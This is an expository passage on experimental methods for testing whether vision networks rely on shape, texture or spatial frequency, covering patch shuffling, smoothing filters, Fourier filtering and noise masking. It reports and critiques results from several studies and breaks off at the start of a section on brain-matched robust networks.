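A follow-up by Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, explored why prompts work for some cues and not for others. They tested newer models on seven other conflicts, such as an object against a word written across it, or a foreground picture against a background one. They searched for prompts on one set of categories and measured the effect on another. For Qwen3.5-9B, the best prompt for the written word raised the share of answers that followed it from 12.0% to 98.5%. The best prompt for the background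 raised the share of answers that followed the background only from 47.1% to 63.2%.

The cues that were hard to steer by prompting were also harder to read from the models' internal features. A linear classifier could identify the object and the word with at least 96% accuracy, but the foreground and background pictures with at most 86%. Adding a few learned inputs to Qwen3.5-9B's image encoder, without changing the model's weights, raised the background share to 97.3%. A prompt may fail because the language part of the model never receives the evidence in a form it can easily use. The researchers did not repeat the test for shape and texture, so it is unclear whether the same problem explains the 49% to 72% range.

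## Testing shape and texture separately with patch shuffling and smoothing

To measure how much a network needs shape or texture in ordinary photographs, where the two agree, the tester weakens shape in one copy of each photograph and texture in another, then compares how much accuracy drops. Cue-conflict images don't measure this because their shape and texture conflict.

### Patch shuffling and patch rotation

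Patch shuffling cuts an image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. The grid size determines how much this disrupts global and local shape. On a 224-pixel image, a 3 × 3 grid has squares about 75 pixels wide. If a cat fills the picture, one square can hold a whole ear, so shuffling mainly disrupts global shape. A 6 × 6 grid has squares about 37 pixels wide and cuts through ears and eyes, so shuffling disrupts local shape too. Mummadi and colleagues point out that a finer grid also disrupts global shape more.

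These labels assume a large object. A bird 60 pixels wide may fit inside one square of the 3 × 3 grid and stay intact. Four squares have only 24 possible orders, so a 2 × 2 shuffle also leaves the whole picture unchanged about 4% of the time unless the program rules that out. Very fine grids can leave too little information to tell networks apart. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), an early study that used shuffling, all the networks scored about the same on the finest grid for this reason.

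Patch rotation turns each square in place by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so the sky stays at the top and the grass at the bottom. The rotation affects textures that have a direction, such as brickwork.

Vision transformers need an extra precaution because they divide the image into square patches, called tokens. If the shuffled squares consist of whole tokens, shuffling changes only the order of the tokens, not their content. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* that this is equivalent to shuffling the position embeddings, the numbers that encode each token's location in the image. No token then has a new edge inside it, whereas a convolutional network's input has new edges at every border between shuffled squares. With 16-pixel tokens and a 224-pixel image, a 7 × 7 grid lines up with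 the tokens, but 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 grids do not.

Qin and colleagues also trained a vision transformer only on shuffled images. It classified 79.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, about 5 points less than the same network trained on intact images, so shuffled images evidently contain enough information to learn most ImageNet classes. But what the network learned from them transferred poorly to a collection of cartoons and other artworks, where it did 17 points worse.

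### Gaussian blur and bilateral filtering

Smoothing an image weakens its texture. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, giving closer pixels more weight. It softens a cat's outline as well as its fur.

A bilateral filter also takes color into account. The weight of each neighboring pixel is:

weight = exp(−distance² / 2σ_s²) × exp(−difference² / 2σ_c²)

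Here "difference" is the difference in color, and σ_s and σ_c set how fast the weight falls with distance and with that difference. Suppose σ_c is 50 in a grayscale image with values from 0 to 255. A pixel on a neighboring hair that differs by 10 levels keeps 98% of its weight, so the fur blends into a smooth surface. A background pixel that differs by 150 levels keeps about 1%, so the outline stays sharp.

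The smoothing filter works on contrast alone, so it can leave texture in place and remove outlines. A zebra's black and white stripes contrast as strongly as any outline, so they largely survive, and a network that relies on them could pass the test. A pale cat's outline against a pale wall disappears along with the texture of its fur.

### Checking what an operation removes

Burgert and colleagues checked their operations on 800 ImageNet photographs with four measures. The first two track texture and the other two track shape:

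- *Local variance* is the average variance of brightness inside windows 11 pixels wide, after the operation divided by before.
- *High-frequency energy* is the share of the image's Fourier energy above a cutoff, again after divided by before.
- *Edge similarity* compares maps of edge strength from the two images, using a standard index of how alike two pictures are.
- *Gradient correlation* is the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the brightness changes in the two images, horizontally and vertically.

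A score of 1 means no change. A good texture filter should score low on the first two measures and high on the other two. A good shape operation should do the reverse.

| Operation | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Median filter | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
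| Box blur (plain average) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Non-local means | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Patch shuffle, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Patch rotation, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

They chose the bilateral filter as the best compromise between removing texture and preserving edges. Non-local means, which averages patches that look alike, preserves edges equally well but leaves about 70% of the texture. Box blur removes most of the texture but also most of the edges.

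Shuffling and rotation get perfect texture scores partly because of the formula. Both create edges at the patch borders, which should add high-frequency energy, but the formula caps the score at 1. The cutoff for "high" frequencies is also only 11 cycles per image, far below the 56 that Shao and colleagues use, so the measure includes much of the detail in an object's parts.

The shape scores have a different weakness in that they compare the two images at the same positions. When Jiang and colleagues shifted a photograph sideways by five pixels, its shape scores fell sharply, although the object was as recognizable as before. A low score after shuffling therefore shows that the edges moved, but it does not measure how hard the object has become to recognize.

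The scores also aren't on a common scale, so they can't be used to tell whether the two kinds of operation are equally severe. The bilateral filter left about half the texture by either measure, while 6 × 6 shuffling left only about a fifth of the edge similarity.

### Twenty people and twelve networks

For their main experiment, Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories. Each photograph had five versions: unaltered, shuffled on a 3 × 3 grid, shuffled on a 6 × 6 grid, smoothed with a bilateral filter, and gray. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. The photographs appeared as briefly as in the cue-conflict study, but participants clicked on a category's name instead of a silhouette. They could also click on "not clear".

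Twelve networks classified the same images. The table gives relative accuracy in percent for people and eight of the networks:

| | Global shape weakened (3 × 3) | Local shape weakened (6 × 6) | Texture weakened | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
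| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 28% of its accuracy on images with weakened local shape, 80% on those with weakened texture, and 92% on those without color. People kept 76%, 98% and almost 100%, respectively. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased toward texture.

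Weakening two properties at once ranked shape, texture and color in the same order. On several sets of everyday photographs, networks were most accurate when only shape was left, less accurate when only texture was left, and lost nearly all their accuracy when only color was left.

A modern training recipe, which trains for longer and alters the training images far more, raised ResNet-50's score on the 6 × 6 grid from 28% to 62%. The network's dependence on local shape is therefore not built into its design. The plain vision transformer scored 64%, so its design may not explain much of its result.

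CLIP came closest to people on the 6 × 6 grid and also with texture weakened. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions encourages more humanlike recognition. CLIP also learned from 400 million images, so its captions are not the only possible reason. The amount of data alone doesn't seem to be enough, because EfficientNet had pretrained on 300 million images and kept only 24%. (EfficientNet's training images were about twice as wide as the test images, which may have hurt it.)

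### Patch borders and familiar training images

To measure the effect of the false edges at patch borders, Burgert and colleagues shuffled each image, cut out the two-pixel-wide strips along the patch borders and pasted these strips onto the unshuffled original. The figures are relative accuracies in percent:

| Network | 4 × 4, borders only | 4 × 4, shuffled | 8 × 8, borders only | 8 × 8, shuffled |
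|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 81 | 55 | 54 | 7 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 84 | 55 | 34 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96 | 86 | 91 | 35 |

Shuffling always did more damage than the borders alone, so they correctly conclude that border artifacts can't explain the results. But the artifacts have a large effect. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, the borders alone lowered the score by 13 points on the 4 × 4 grid, and shuffling lowered it by 16. The comparison probably overstates the role of false edges somewhat, because the strips also interrupt real outlines. The strips cover about 12% of the picture on the 8 × 8 grid.

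The form of the patches also matters. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) tested 43 models on photographs from 16 categories, shuffled in several ways. Average accuracy was 69% with an 8 × 8 grid of squares but 34% when they turned the grid by 45 degrees to make diamonds of similar size. Both versions scatter the object about equally, so much of this gap must come from the patches themselves.

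Square patches were also almost trivial for some models and very hard for others, including the VGG and Inception networks. Heinert and colleagues therefore preferred *Voronoi shuffling*. A program picks 32 random points and assigns every pixel to the nearest one, which divides the picture into 32 irregular polygons. It then fills each polygon with a piece from a random place in the same photograph. Average accuracy on these images was 85%.

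Training can also make shuffled images familiar to a network. CutMix, a common augmentation, pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another, and random erasing covers a rectangle. A network trained this way has seen many objects with false straight edges and missing parts. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between the augmentations and the shuffling may affect their results.

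Their list of training recipes suggests the effect could be substantial. The eight networks listed with CutMix kept between 44% and 76% of their accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid, and the four without it kept between 22% and 42%. The networks differ in many other ways, and Burgert and colleagues had to piece together some recipes from scattered documentation, so this pattern doesn't prove CutMix caused the difference. Training the same ResNet-50 with and without CutMix would test this directly. If CutMix accounts for most of the rise from 28% to 62%, the modern network may tolerate patch borders better without relying any less on local shape in an intact photograph.

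### Shuffling features inside the network

Shuffling the network's internal features instead of the image avoids patch borders. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) did this in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* because shuffling an image also damages the parts of objects and adds high-contrast edges.

A base network was trained first, with each of its features depending on a small square of the image, only 11 pixels wide in one version. A second network then learned to combine these features across the whole image. At test time, the features were shuffled between locations before the second network received them. Each feature stayed intact, so any drop in accuracy came from the features' new positions.

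In a control, features moved only between neighboring locations. Accuracy fell much less than when features moved across the whole image, which suggests that the larger loss came more from the broken arrangement than from the shuffling itself.

The effect of shuffling varied widely between ImageNet classes. Farahat and colleagues divided each class's score after shuffling by its score before, and the ratios ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Scores barely fell for zebra, brain coral and rapeseed, which have distinctive surfaces, and fell most for water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart. On a collection of animal photographs, the ratios ranged only from 0.61 to 0.96.

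### Results by class and by type of image

In Burgert and colleagues' tests on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 24% of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid and 62% with texture weakened. Local shape mattered more than color for 94% of classes, and texture mattered more than color for 78%.

Texture mattered more here than in the 16-category experiment, where the network kept 80%. One reason may be that ImageNet requires finer distinctions, such as telling apart dog breeds with similar bodies but different coats. The Chesapeake Bay retriever, the stingray and the bath towel were among the classes most dependent on texture.

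The order of importance changed with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues compared five sets of everyday photographs, five medical sets and five sets of satellite pictures:

- On everyday photographs, weakening local shape cost the most accuracy.
- On most of the medical sets, removing color caused a substantial loss. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which are gray already. Weakening texture had a moderate effect on tissue and blood-cell images and little on skin and retina images.
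- On satellite pictures, weakening texture did much more damage than in the other two groups, and removing color also hurt. Many of the classes, such as fields and residential areas, are themselves large-scale textures.

Pretraining explains only part of the difference. The medical and satellite networks were trained from scratch, while the main results for everyday photographs came from networks pretrained on ImageNet. When Burgert and colleagues pretrained the satellite networks too, the performance loss from weakening texture or removing color shrank by up to 20%, and the loss from shuffling grew by up to 7%. But even networks trained from scratch on everyday photographs depended most on local shape.

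Some of the medical results also come from weak classifiers. The retina classifier labeled only 57.5% of images correctly before any change, so its accuracy had little room to fall. And a filter of fixed strength may remove a decisive pattern from a satellite picture but only irrelevant detail from a photograph of a dog, so the test may have been harder for some groups of images than for others.

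### Matching operations by the class information they remove

In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues objected to the comparison between shape and texture itself. If shuffling removes most of what identifies a cat and smoothing removes only a little, a network will lose more accuracy from shuffling even when it relies equally on shape and texture. They proposed measuring how much class information each operation removes and comparing only operations that remove about the same amount.

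Their measure is the Semantic Degradation Index, or SDI. It does not use the networks under test:

1. Shrink each image to 128 × 128 pixels and divide it into regions at three scales: the whole image, quarters and sixteenths.
2. In each region, compute wavelet coefficients, which record how strongly patterns of different sizes and directions appear at each position.
3. Using only the unaltered images, find up to 15 combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories.
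4. Compute the same combinations for the altered images and measure how well the categories still separate.

Separation, J, is the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them. The between-category scatter S_B adds up the squared distances from each category's average to the overall average, counting each category once per image. The within-category scatter S_W adds up the squared distances from each image to its own category's average. Then:

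J = S_B / S_W

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

If S_B is 60 and S_W is 20 for the original images, J is 3. If blurring reduces S_B to 30 and leaves S_W at 20, J falls to 1.5 and the SDI is 0.5. An SDI of 0 means that the categories separate as well as they did in the original images.

Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to disrupt texture and grid distortion to disrupt shape. They applied both at many strengths to 800 photographs from 16 categories. Wherever the SDI values of the two operations overlapped, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

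Matching was not the only reason for the reversal. Before any matching, Jiang and colleagues compared the networks at one representative strength of each operation. These are the percentages of accuracy the networks kept:

| Network | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 72.3 | 87.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4 | 74.5 | 89.8 |
| EfficientNet | 75.5 | 72.7 | 94.1 |
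| InceptionV3 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 90.4 |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0 | 72.1 | 95.4 |

Before matching, blur did more damage to four of the five networks, so at these settings matching changed the order only for EfficientNet. Much of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues probably comes from using different operations. Grid distortion bends an object's parts, such as an ear, but keeps them in one piece, whereas shuffling may split them up. Grid distortion had edge scores about as low as 6 × 6 shuffling (0.22 for edge similarity and 0.02 for gradient correlation), yet ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy, compared with 28% after shuffling in the earlier study. The networks' training and the scoring may also have differed.

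Gaussian blur also removes texture less selectively than the bilateral filter, because it blurs the edge of an eye along with the fur around it. A network that relies on small, sharp parts would lose accuracy under blur, and Burgert and colleagues would classify that as reliance on local shape.

The SDI measures how much harder the task becomes for a simple wavelet-based classifier, but the same change might affect a network or a person more or less. The method also finds the combinations in step 3 using the same 800 images that set the baseline, and it can draw on up to 512 features. Some of the original separation may therefore reflect quirks of those images, and even a harmless alteration could raise the SDI. Three other measures of class separation gave broadly similar trends. Computing the SDI of the five-pixel shift would be a useful further check, since it should be close to zero.

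### What would settle the disagreement

Both studies distinguish a model's reliance on a feature from the preference that cue-conflict images measure. Both find that color matters least in everyday photographs, and that vision transformers generally lose less accuracy than convolutional networks. When Jiang and colleagues used the networks' features to predict brain activity in eight people looking at photographs, blurring or bending the images made the predictions worse, but again less so for the transformers.

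Results from a third pair of operations also support ranking texture first. Heinert and colleagues removed texture with *edge-enhancing diffusion*, which spreads color along edges but hardly across them, applied in 16,384 small steps. ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, classified 98.9% of the original photographs correctly, 84.8% after Voronoi shuffling and only 32.6% after diffusion. The average polygon in the Voronoi shuffling had about the same area as a square in a 6 × 6 grid, so the size of the pieces doesn't explain why shuffling did so little damage here. But nobody matched the strength of the two operations, and so many steps of diffusion may remove far more than texture.

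Kim and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 scored nearly equally on their separate shape and texture images, which fits the claim that it has no strong texture bias. But when they applied the measure of Burgert and colleagues to networks whose training should have pushed them toward shape, it showed no clear change for networks trained on distorted textures, and apparently a shift toward texture for three networks trained to follow shape in images whose shape and texture conflict. Either the measure misses real changes or the training did not have the expected effect.

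A better experiment would test the same networks on the same photographs after shuffling, grid distortion, bilateral filtering and Gaussian blur, each at several strengths. If both texture filters reduced accuracy more than both shape operations when the images were equally damaged, that would be strong evidence that the networks rely on texture. If the result depended on which filter was compared with which shape operation, "shape or texture" would be too coarse a question, and the tester should instead report which operation reduced accuracy.

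Checking that patch shuffling and smoothing damage images equally also requires a better measure than wavelets. One option is to train a new network on each kind of altered image and see how well it learns to classify them, which measures how much usable information is left. Another is to adjust the two operations until they reduce people's accuracy by the same amount.

The results from Burgert and colleagues allow a rough version of the second option. People lost 3.5% of their accuracy on the 3 × 3 grid and 2.1% with the bilateral filter, so the two were about equally hard for them. Eleven of the twelve networks lost more with the filter than on the grid. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost 17% on the grid and 20% with the filter. By this standard, most of the networks relied on texture slightly more than on global shape, although people made so few errors that the match is imprecise.

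The 6 × 6 grid lowered people's accuracy by 24%, and no texture filter matched that drop. To compare local shape with texture on equal terms, a tester would need a texture filter strong enough to lower people's accuracy by the same amount.

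## Testing spatial frequency with filters and masking noise

Spatial frequency is easier to isolate than shape or texture. A tester can choose a band in cycles per image, remove it almost exactly and count how many of the model's answers change. Interpreting the result is harder, because fur, outlines and color casts don't each occupy a separate band.

### How a Fourier filter works

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the basic recipe, which a program applies to each color channel in turn:

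1. Compute the channel's Fourier transform. This is a grid of numbers as large as the image, and each number records the strength and position of one wave. The zero frequency, which is the channel's average brightness, goes in the center.
2. Make a mask of the same size, with a value between 0 and 1 for each wave.
3. Multiply the grid by the mask.
4. Reverse the transform to get an image back.

A wave with u cycles across the image and v cycles down it has the frequency f = √(u² + v²). The type of filter depends only on the mask, H:

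- *Low-pass*: H is 1 where f is at most the cutoff c, and 0 elsewhere.
- *High-pass*: H is 1 where f is above c, and 0 elsewhere.
- *Band-pass*: H is 1 between two cutoffs and 0 elsewhere. Swapping the ones and zeros gives a band-stop filter.
- *Notch*: H is 0 in a small spot around one wave (u, v) and its mirror entry (−u, −v), and 1 elsewhere.

A notch filter suits an artifact with a single spacing and direction. If a scanner leaves faint vertical stripes every 4 pixels on images 224 pixels wide, the tester removes the frequency components at (56, 0) and (−56, 0), which changes the rest of the picture very little.

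For the other filters, the tester should try a series of cutoffs, each double the last. *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (Jo and Bengio, 2017) points out that in natural images, a wave's power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its frequency. But each octave, or doubling of frequency, contains about four times as many waves as the one below it, so every octave has about the same energy. Removing the band from 56 to 112 cycles per image therefore removes about as much contrast as removing the band from 7 to 14, even though it deletes far more waves.

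Published cutoffs are hard to compare. The code in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) sets the cutoff as a fraction of the highest frequency and uses a square mask, which keeps diagonal waves up to 1.41 times the cutoff. Other researchers give the cutoff as the radius of a circle on 32-pixel images. A row of 32 pixels can hold at most 16 cycles, so everything they call "high" would count as low or medium in a 224-pixel photograph.

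### Ringing, lost brightness and faint images

A mask that drops abruptly from 1 to 0 causes ringing, which appears as ripples beside strong edges. A sharp edge is a sum of waves of many frequencies, which cancel out in the flat areas on either side. When the highest frequencies are removed, the remaining waves no longer cancel completely. With a cutoff of 28 cycles per image on a 224-pixel image, the ripples are about 8 pixels apart, and a network could respond to them as it would to texture.

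A mask with a gradual slope, such as a Gaussian, avoids the ripples but lets through some of what it should remove. If the mask is H = exp(−f² / 2s²) and s is 28 cycles per image, a wave at 56 cycles keeps 14% of its strength. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), networks had to tell which data set an image came from. With a gradual high-pass filter, they did well even at strict cutoffs, probably in part because of such leakage. If a model scores about the same with a sharp mask and a gradual one, neither ripples nor leakage is likely to explain the result.

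A high-pass filter also removes a picture's average pixel value (the zero frequency), so the remaining values center on zero and many are negative. A program that saves them as an ordinary image turns all the negative values black, so the tester has to add an average back. As with a replaced color channel, using each picture's own average preserves most of a color cast, while using a shared average removes it. A tester who adds the same mid-gray to every picture might therefore blame a drop in accuracy on the missing coarse layout when the lost color cast caused it. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) avoided this problem by using gray images and restoring their mean gray value after filtering.

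High-pass images are also faint. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) had to rescale theirs to make the contents visible in print in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, so published examples can look much clearer than the actual filtered images. Multiplying the filtered values by a constant can restore contrast, but it also amplifies camera noise and compression marks. As a control, the tester can lower the contrast of the unfiltered images to the same level. If the model fails on those too, the problem may be faintness rather than the missing low frequencies.

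### Early experiments with filtered images

Jo and Bengio were among the first to use Fourier filters to study what networks learn. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel pictures in ten classes. One filter removed all frequencies above 11 cycles per image, and another removed a random 10% of the waves. People could still recognize the objects after either filter. The table gives the error rates of a 200-layer ResNet, in percent:

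| Training images | Tested on unfiltered | Tested on low-pass | Tested on randomly filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Low-pass | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Jo and Bengio conclude that networks rely on surface statistics instead of learning abstract concepts. The second row shows that the low frequencies contain nearly all the information the task requires. The ordinary network's 23.4% error could therefore come from relying on fine detail it didn't need, or from not having been trained on smooth, rippled pictures. Adding filtered pictures to the training set closed most of the gap, which is compatible with both explanations.

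Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 pictures into low- and high-frequency parts at 12 cycles per image. In eight selected examples, a ResNet-18 correctly classified the high-frequency part, which people can hardly make out, and misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original. These examples show that a network can use detail people barely see, but because they were selected, they don't show how often it does.

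They also trained networks on each part alone and tested them on ordinary pictures. The network trained on low frequencies got 75% right, and the one trained on high frequencies got 10%, no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues infer that low-frequency patterns generalize better. But the test pictures were full of low frequencies that the high-frequency network had never seen.

Yin and colleagues removed this mismatch by filtering both the training and the test images. Their ImageNet networks reached over 50% accuracy on high-pass images that people could hardly see, and over 30% on low-pass images that looked like blobs of color, so both high and low frequencies contain useful information. As with the breast cancer slides, training a network on filtered images can't show which of the two an ordinary network relies on.

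### Masking one band with noise

A tester can also add noise at the same frequencies as a band instead of removing the band. Vision scientists call this *critical band masking* and took the idea from research on hearing. If weak noise in a band disrupts recognition, the observer is sensitive to that band.

Subramanian and colleagues used this method to compare 14 people with 76 networks on photographs from 16 everyday categories. They converted the photographs to grayscale and reduced their contrast to 20%, so that the noise would not push pixels past black or white. They then added noise to each test image in one of seven octave-wide bands, at one of four strengths, or left the image without noise. For each band, they found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to the seven results and took its width at half its height as the observer's bandwidth.

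The human band was 1.0 octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier studies had found bands of similar width for recognizing letters and detecting striped patterns. Every network had a wider band, from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise both coarser and finer than the human band therefore caused errors in the networks, although people could ignore it.

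Some of this width may reflect a network's low accuracy on the test images even without noise. Gray images at 20% contrast are unlike most training photographs, and a network that barely exceeds the 50% accuracy threshold on them will fall below it with a little noise in any band. Its curve will look wide even if it doesn't particularly rely on most of those frequencies. Reporting each network's accuracy without noise next to its bandwidth would help readers judge this.

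Masking and deletion can also produce different results. If two bands contain the same evidence, deleting one has little effect on the model, but noise in that band can still mislead it by adding false detail. Subramanian and colleagues note that the two methods also produce different results for people.

Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias on the cue-conflict images. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation between networks, and adding the curve's center and peak sensitivity raised this to 51%. Networks with wider bands tended to have higher adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand tiny changes computed to cause errors. As adversarial training made a ResNet-50 more robust, its band grew wider and less like the human one. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing a network's band might make the network more robust.

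### Mapping sensitivity one wave at a time

Noise in an octave mixes waves of many frequencies and directions. Yin and colleagues added single waves instead:

X′ = X + r × v × U

Here X is the image and U is one wave, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. v sets the wave's strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. A *Fourier heat map* shows the model's error rate over many images for each wave, as a color at that wave's position in the Fourier grid. Its axes are horizontal and vertical frequency, so unlike an explanation heatmap, it doesn't show which parts of a photograph the model relies on.

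On ImageNet, v was 15.7, which means a wave brightens or darkens any pixel of a 224 × 224 image by at most about a tenth of the full range. An ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies on the map. Training with random noise made it more robust at higher frequencies and less robust at the lowest ones. The map covered only the central 63 × 63 waves, which reach 31 cycles in each direction, so it omitted most of the human band and everything finer.

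Such maps can guide training by showing the frequencies at which to add noise, but matching the frequencies of a disturbance may not be enough to prepare a model for it. Yin and colleagues tested this with artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. One difference between the noise and the fog is that the waves in the noise had random positions.

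### Scrambling phase

A wave's position, meaning where its light and dark stripes fall, is its *phase*. A tester can scramble the phases outside a chosen band and leave every wave at its original strength. Shao and colleagues compute the new phase of each wave as follows:

new phase = angle of [M × e^(iφ) + (1 − M) × e^(iρ)]

The original phase is φ, and ρ is a random phase. The mask M is 1 where the original phase should be kept and 0 where the phase should be random, and it changes gradually in between. Each phase is an angle, and the formula produces a new angle between φ and ρ, depending on M.

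Scrambling keeps the picture's contrast at every frequency, so it doesn't make the picture fainter the way filtering does. But a zebra's stripes still add contrast at their usual spacing after scrambling randomizes their positions, so a network that only needs to detect that spacing may be unaffected.

### Why high frequency does not mean texture

Equating high frequencies with texture and low ones with shape is only a rule of thumb, as a simple pattern shows. If ten pairs of black and white bars run across an image, their Fourier transform contains a wave at 10 cycles per image and weaker ones at 30, 50 and 70, with a third, a fifth and a seventh of its strength, and so on.

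A low-pass filter at 28 cycles keeps the first wave, so the bars remain visible with soft edges. If the bars are the stripes of a zebra that fills the picture, the filter has preserved a texture. A high-pass filter at 28 cycles removes the first wave but keeps the bars' edges. For the same reason, a high-pass filtered photograph often looks like a line drawing, with its shapes still visible although the low frequencies are gone.

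A sharp outline forms where waves of many spatial frequencies pass from dark to light at the same place. Scrambling the waves' phases destroys the outline but doesn't change the strength of any frequency, so you can't tell from the strengths alone whether an image contains an outline.

The rule of thumb works for some images. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred a CLIP model's test images without retraining the model. Its shape bias was 60% on sharp images and rose steadily as the blur got stronger. The overlap between the model's errors and people's also rose, from 0.28 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

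Wolff and colleagues attribute the higher shape bias to the loss of high-frequency texture. This is plausible if most of the texture in the cue-conflict images is fine, since the same blur would not have removed broad stripes. Their result also means that a model's published shape bias depends on how sharp the test images were.

### Frequencies that are enough to recognize one class

A few frequencies may be enough for a model to recognize one class, even if it needs many more for the others. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, searched for such sets in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes:

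1. Remove one frequency from all images of a class and record how much the model's loss, its penalty for wrong or unsure answers, increases. Repeat for every frequency.
2. Keep the 5% of frequencies whose removal did the most damage.
3. Filter the test images of all ten classes so that only these frequencies remain.
4. Compute the *true positive rate*, the share of the class's own images that the model still recognizes, and the *false positive rate*, the share of other images that it now assigns to the class.

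If the true positive rate is high, the few remaining frequencies are enough for the model to give the right label. If the false positive rate is high as well, they also draw images of other objects toward that label. Wang and colleagues take the combination as the sign of a *frequency shortcut*. The table shows some of their results in percent. The second network also trained on stylized pictures, which make texture less useful:

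| Network | Class | Recognized before filtering | True positives after | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 96 | 80 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 94 | 54 | 18.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Ox | 92 | 2 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-18, stylized | Siamese cat | 96 | 98 | 54.7 |
| ResNet-18, stylized | Zebra | 96 | 6 | 0.2 |

For the zebra, the frequencies seem to encode the stripes. The ordinary network also confidently labeled a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra. Training on stylized pictures removed this shortcut but introduced one for Siamese cats, which Wang and colleagues attribute to shape. A small set of frequencies can evidently encode either texture or shape.

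A network may also have a high false positive rate because removing 95% of the frequencies makes every picture look strange, and it gives strange pictures the same label. The stylized network classified more than half of the other objects as Siamese cats, so this bias may account for some of its 98% true positive rate. Keeping a random 5% of the frequencies would be a good control. If the network still produced the label "Siamese cat" just as often, the selected frequencies would have no special connection with cats.

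Removing frequencies one at a time can also miss a shortcut. If two frequencies can substitute for each other, removing either one alone does little damage, and both get a low rank. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) therefore tests random groups of frequencies and narrows down the best ones in stages. On the same ten classes, using about 5% of the frequencies, ResNet-18 recognized 2% of oxen with the old method's selection and 90% with the new method's.

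The new method was also fast enough to run on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-18 recognized 66% of window screens in ordinary photographs and 94% in filtered ones. This version identifies shortcuts by true positives alone, which is risky because a few isolated waves could make almost any picture look like a mesh. This problem would show up only in the false positive rate.

These frequencies act as shortcuts in the usual sense, cues that fail where the model is meant to work, only on some kinds of images. Classes with strong frequency shortcuts did better than other classes on photographs with noise, blur and similar damage, but worse on cartoons, paintings and other renditions. Wang and colleagues caution that a model may use other evidence even when a few frequencies would be enough.

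### Does the human frequency band make networks robust?

Subramanian and colleagues suggested that a narrower, more human-like frequency band might help networks resist attacks, but their data were mostly correlational. In May 2026, Shao and colleagues tested this causal claim by changing the frequencies that networks rely on.

The experiment started with seven networks that were already unusually robust. Each had learned to classify photographs and to match brain activity from one region of the human visual system. Networks matched to later regions in the visual pathway resisted attacks better than those matched to earlier regions. Four comparison networks had learned without brain data, with random signals, or with brain responses to the wrong pictures.

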